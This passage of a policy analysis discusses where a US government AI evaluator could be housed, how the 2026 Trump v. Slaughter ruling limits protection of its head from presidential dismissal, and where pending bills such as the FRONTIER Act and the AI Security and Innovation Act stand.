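Setting up such a laboratory takes about 18 months. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists suggested a quicker way to apply the same idea, which is to have existing centers that work for the Pentagon check the government's secret standards for AI hacking ability. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and the limits on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. They would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the NSA is also part of the Pentagon.

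### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, an American lawmaker who wanted an independent evaluator could have modeled it on the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president could dismiss only for cause. The Supreme Court allowed this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935 but overruled that case six to three in June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. On the same day, the court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI evaluator lacks.

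The court did not fully define executive power, but said an agency exercises it when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". This includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies in the government's name. An agency that licensed auditors or ordered a developer to withdraw a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the president could dismiss its head at will. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an evaluator power over companies and giving its head some protection from dismissal by the president. Even the second option is doubtful after the accident investigators' defeat in October.

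A less obvious option is to leave the center inside a department and have Congress restrict when its director can be dismissed. The ruling did not settle whether Congress can do this for "inferior officers", who work under a superior appointed by the president. Older decisions allowed it for some of them, especially those with narrow duties and no role in making policy. A director of testing appointed by the commerce secretary might fit that description, while the head of a separate agency would not. If those decisions still hold, Congress could protect the director of a small unit in Commerce more securely than the head of an independent commission. However, the ruling's reasoning puts those decisions in doubt, and none of the current bills includes such a protection.

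The private laboratory would avoid part of the problem, because its director would not be a government officer whom the president could dismiss. But the president could still tell the commerce secretary to end the contract.

Congress could also require the Senate to confirm the head, or require a quorum for a commission to act. But a president can halt a commission that needs a quorum by dismissing enough members. Procedural rules look safer, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A deadline for publishing test results would be a procedural rule, though one written for a single evaluator might still be challenged.

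The FRONTIER Act has something close to this. Within 30 days of receiving an audit, a very large developer would have to post a summary and a redacted copy on its own website. Officials could not stop these reports by telling the US center to pause, as they did in June. The under secretary would still decide disputes about whether a developer had redacted too much.

### What is left for the next Congress

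The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Home | Who picks the head | What it could compel | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST | Commerce secretary | Nothing | Committee approval, 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce, outside NIST | Commerce secretary | Private audits and incident reports | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
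| FRONTIER Act | New under secretary in Commerce | Commerce secretary | Private audits; the secretary could suspend a model | Sent to committee, 23 July 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | No separate head | Testing, and access to code, data and weights | Sent to committee, 29 September 2025 |
| National AI laboratory | Private operator, with Commerce as sponsor | Usually the operator | Nothing | Think-tank plan |

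Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The AI Security and Innovation Act has come closest to passing, with a unanimous committee vote, and its sponsors could reintroduce it with little rewriting. Democrats take over the majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

Lawmakers behind newer efforts have not yet said where an evaluator should be housed. In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bill on catastrophic risks but had not released the text. On 19 November, a group of 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI safety caucus that intends to promote legislation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

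Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told *Transformer* that nothing might happen until an accident or a frightening new capability created sudden interest in strengthening the center. Governments split up nuclear and offshore regulation in a similar hurry. This is a good reason to require the study of the center's location and conduct it now, with the Department of Energy and a private laboratory among the options.
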